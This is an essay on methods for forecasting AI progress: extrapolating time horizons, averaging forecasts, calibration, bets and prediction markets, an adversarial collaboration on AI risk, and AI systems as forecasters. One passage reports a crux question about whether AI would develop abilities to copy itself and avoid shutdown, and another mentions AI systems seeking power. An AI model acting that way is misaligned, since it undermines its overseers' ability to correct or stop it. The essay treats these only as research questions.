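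The weakest step in extrapolating a trend is linking it to the event people care about. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With his doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the trend. The AI Futures Project later conceded that perhaps no finite horizon is equivalent to an automated coder.

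### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Forecasters can also ask how long similar technologies took. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", 18 years before a reactor generated electricity. *Overconfident Pessimism*, which collects these examples, suggests that Wright saw no solution and mistook this for evidence that flight was far away.

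Famous surprises are a biased sample, as one reader of that post objected. Five years before the first moon landing, for example, people correctly thought it was a few years off. A fair comparison needs a list of technologies chosen without knowing when each arrived.

Even then, the answer depends on what the forecaster counts. Suppose that researchers have failed to solve a problem for n years. If every year has the same unknown chance of success, and we have no other information about that chance, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives:

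chance of success within the next m years = m / (n + m + 1)

After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 12%, so even unbroken failure doesn't justify a forecast of "never". But effort may matter more than years. If researchers will put as much work into the problem in the next ten years as in the previous 70, m and n are equal when measured in work, and the chance is about 50%. Forecasters can therefore reasonably differ by a factor of four, depending on whether they count years or work.

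### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts cancels some of the individual errors. For probabilities, the gain is exact:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The squared error of an averaged forecast is lower than the average squared error of the individual forecasts by an amount equal to their variance. If three people say 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors average 0.31, but the averaged forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25. If they say 5%, 10% and 15%, averaging gains almost nothing, because all three are too low by similar amounts. For the same reason, combining forecasts could not have corrected the surveys that put AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem decades away.

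An average of forecasts can also be too close to 50%. Suppose two people start at even odds and each finds separate evidence that makes an event four times as likely as not. Each forecasts 80%, and their average is also 80%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should forecast 94%. If they had both read the same announcement instead, 80% would be right. AI forecasters mostly follow the same few model releases, so there is seldom a good reason to move their average further from 50%.

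Averaging a large crowd's forecasts helps only if its weaker members contribute some information. In a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems compete with professional forecasters. The ten best AI systems, working as a team, scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

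### Calibration training

People can practise stating probabilities by writing down predictions with a confidence for each, then checking how often they were wrong when they felt 90% sure. Weather forecasters get this feedback constantly, which is one explanation for their good calibration.

Some exercises reduce overconfidence before the outcome of a forecast is known. *Overconfident Pessimism* cites studies in which people's 80% confidence ranges contained the right answer only 30% to 40% of the time. When researchers asked for the low end and the high end in separate steps, so that people had to think of reasons for each, the figure rose to nearly 60%, which is still well short of 80%.

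Another exercise is to imagine that the technology exists 20 years from now and explain how it came about. A person who is too hopeful can instead imagine that the technology failed. One reader of the post said the exercise had never given them a new idea, so it may suit some people better than others.

Several studies found that training in one subject improves calibration in others. But the post's author, replying to a reader, knew of no study testing whether practice on short-term questions helps with long-term ones. Someone who has learned to forecast next week's news may therefore be badly overconfident about 2040. The author also advises recording predictions that something *won't* happen, because scientists who would never promise AI soon may feel that "not for fifty years" is merely sceptical.

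### Bets and markets

A public bet requires two people to agree on terms. Eliezer Yudkowsky bet Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. According to the AI Forecast Ledger, the AI had to be built before the contest and reach the gold-medal cutoff under competition conditions. Google DeepMind's system did so in July 2025, which left little room to dispute the outcome.

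We can't tell from the result how wrong Christiano was, because a bet shows only which side of the odds each person is on. Someone who stakes $300 against $100 may think the other side has a 24% chance of winning, or a 1% chance.

Bets also work badly over long periods. Suppose two people each set aside $100 for ten years, and the winner takes both stakes. If they could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, each gives up about $148 for a chance at $200, so neither should accept without being at least 74% sure of winning. Two people who put the same event at 65% and 35% disagree a lot, but each is only 65% sure of winning, so neither would take the bet. If the bet is on a catastrophe, nobody could collect after it happened.

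Prediction markets let people bet on whether an event will happen. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and trades at 30 cents, traders put the chance at roughly 30%, and anyone with better information can profit by trading, which moves the price. These prices are hard to beat. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI and human forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 sets of forecasts on those questions and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters, because the price they had seen was ten days older.

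Superforecasters came close to beating the market on 57 questions from July 2024, with an average squared error of 0.083 against the market's 0.100. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets shifted sharply towards expecting American interest rates to stop rising, while its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells forecasts and chose this example itself, but it does show traders overreacting to dramatic news, as they could after an AI breakthrough.

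### Publishing revisions

Some forecasters publicly grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report has now graded 69 of its predictions, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Its misses were usually about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but this happened later.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be lenient. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, the report marked two as correct, three as wrong and five as partly correct. The success rate is 20% if only the correct predictions count and 70% if the partly correct ones count too. The report publishes each prediction's original wording and the reason for each verdict, so readers can judge the grading themselves.

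Explaining a revision lets readers accept only part of it. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues listed the causes, including new data, a faster estimated trend and the impressiveness of one new model. A reader who finds that model less impressive can undo that part of the change and keep the rest.

In November the group revised its forecast again, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic far more than the group's model had predicted. Lifland and colleagues had run the model many times with different assumptions, and they now kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. These gave a median of February 2027 for an AI that could replace human researchers, while simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Very few runs had shown that much acceleration, so if METR's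 estimate is too high, the group has discarded the more accurate runs and kept less accurate ones. They also tried to find out why their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

### When argument does not settle it

Disagreement can reveal errors if each side has to find out what would change the other's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls such a project an adversarial collaboration.

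Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain the gap between them.

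The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would alarm the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, while a negative result would reassure the worried group. Yet for the median pair of participants, the answer should close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between their estimates.

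Measuring the gap in percentage points hides some movement. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 0.72% would have multiplied their estimate of the risk by six but narrowed the gap by less than one point. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if one question could settle such a large disagreement, people would probably already disagree less. The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

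Much of the dispute was about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the risk of extinction or other severe harm over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

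Comparison with the past did not help settle the disagreement, because the two sides chose different precedents. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. One reader of the report thought the worried side needed longer arguments because it was predicting a break with precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy, is a strong sign of a weak argument. That was a good reply at the time, but several scored questions have since shown that superforecasters expected too little progress from AI, so their resistance is now weaker evidence against the worried side.

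### Overcorrection

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser attributes this partly to the failure of the founders' forecasts, which older researchers remembered and warned younger ones about. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived in 1974. A few years later the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". Muehlhauser knows of no other poll on the subject between the 1972 survey and one in 2005.

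The caution was justified at first. Nobody built a human-level machine in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s, so researchers who kept quiet about the prospect made no error that scoring would detect. Caution becomes a bias when people keep discounting claims after their reasons for doing so have changed.

Brooks, a roboticist, argues that breathless predictions about AI "have happened for seven decades in a row". He denies that we are about to replace scientists with AI programs, or manual workers with humanoid robots. His doubts about robots fit the evidence that AI still struggles with physical work. But the failures of chess programs and expert systems are weak evidence about systems that have since proved famous theorems, and those proofs weaken his case about scientists.

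Sceptics should discount bold claims about AI less as more of them come true. Suppose that 10% of such claims come true in ordinary times and 60% in times of rapid progress, and that a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that progress is now rapid. The sceptic should then give the next claim a 20% chance of coming true. If three independent claims in a row come true, the sceptic should raise the chance that progress is rapid to 98%, and give the next claim a 59% chance. Someone who still gives it 10%, because AI claims usually fail, is ignoring the evidence from those three claims.

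People can also correct the same error twice. If a company's engineers expect a product in six months and its cautious chief executive announces 12 months, a reader who triples every company estimate will expect it in three years.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might offer an outside check, since they can consider far more evidence than a person can. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly higher than superforecasters on market questions. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the institute thought the results fitted AI systems matching superforecasters better than surpassing them.

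Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts once, in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so AI systems might be copying the market instead of forecasting.

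Dominus's figures support the worry about copying. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments lowered the score. However, these were basic models without the tools that Cassi's system has, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

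The objection about old human forecasts does not apply to Metaculus's tournament, because its professionals make new forecasts each time. The AI team trailed them by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, when the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his judgement from the previous year that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the tournament results support his change of mind.

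Skill at forecasting interest rates and elections may not extend to scientific progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions based on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. GPT-5.4, the newest model, picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, but correctly predicted whether a stated result would happen only 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On these yes-or-no questions, all six models were overconfident, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 16 to 31 percentage points on average.

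The questions were very hard because many of the false findings were small alterations of real ones. For example, GPT-5.4 rejected a true result about painkillers in mice and accepted an altered version. People did better under the same conditions, scoring 73% against GPT-4o's 52.5%, but that comparison covered only 100 events in AI research, and GPT-4o is a much older model.

Wu and colleagues also found that every model predicted the advances too late, GPT-5.4 by a median of 6.5 months. Part of this lateness is a selection effect. The events had all happened by March 2026, so a forecast of 2029 could only be too late, and the test excluded advances that still hadn't happened. A separate question avoids most of this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on a test of computer use was 79.6%, the models were asked to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so the next month, and all of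 them had predicted a later date. One question is weak evidence, but anyone who uses AI to correct an enthusiast's forecast should expect the AI to have biases of its own.

### A worked correction

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a chief executive says, "In six months, AI will do a month of a programmer's work by itself."

The claim needs criteria first. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, so we could count the claim as true when METR estimates a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours for any publicly available model. We would use the model's release date, not the date of METR's report. If METR changes its tasks so much that results are no longer comparable, three judges named in advance would decide. Because the criterion is METR's published estimate, errors in its measurements can't cause a dispute over who won, although they may still affect what the result means for real jobs.

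Growing from 27 hours to 160 hours takes 2.57 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would take 9.2 months, until early September 2027. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would take 18 months, until June 2028. The executive's forecast requires a doubling every 2.3 months, which is much faster than even the recent trend.

Then we widen the delay based on how earlier claims turned out. Todd's comparison suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that range, since it came true after about six to eight months on a generous measure and 18 on a strict one. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 65% to 75% of their scenario's pace, which would stretch six months to eight or nine. If we treat six to 18 months as an 80% range, its geometric mean is 10.4 months.

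We now have two estimates, one from the trend and one from the record. Giving them equal weight, and reserving 10% for a long interruption such as a deliberate slowdown, we get:

P(arrival within t months) = 0.9 × ½ [Φ(ln(t/9.2)/0.52) + Φ(ln(t/10.4)/0.43)]

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. The numbers 0.52 and 0.43 set the spread so that each estimate alone gives a 90% chance of arrival within 18 months. The first column of results in the table comes from this formula, and the other columns show how the results change if we doubt the delay record.

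| Arrival by | Record trusted | Company's date taken as an honest median | Companies usually take three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | 14% | 32% | 9% |
| 1 September 2027 | 38% | 59% | 24% |
| 1 December 2027 | 60% | 74% | 39% |
| 1 June 2028 | 81% | 85% | 63% |
| 1 December 2028 | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Median date | October 2027 | July 2027 | February 2028 |

A reader could justify using the middle column because the record contains only a few claims, mostly from before AI began to speed up research as much as METR now estimates, and because the executive may have seen an unreleased model. The last column is also defensible, since Todd's reading is generous and a strict grader would say that Amodei's forecast took three times as long as promised to come true.

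The choice moves the median by seven months. It has the largest effect on the chance of success by the promised date, which ranges from 9% to 32%. The columns give nearly the same chance of success by the end of 2028. A forecaster who gives the first column half the weight and the others a quarter each would put the chance of success by 1 June at 17% and by 1 December 2027 at 58%.

New results should change these numbers, but a single measurement may not change them much. By 1 March 2027 the horizon should be about 48 hours if the recent trend continues, 66 if the executive is right and 36 if growth falls back to the old rate. METR's margin of error for one model in early 2026 was wider than the 30-hour gap between the highest and lowest of these figures, so it would probably take several new models to show which forecast is right.
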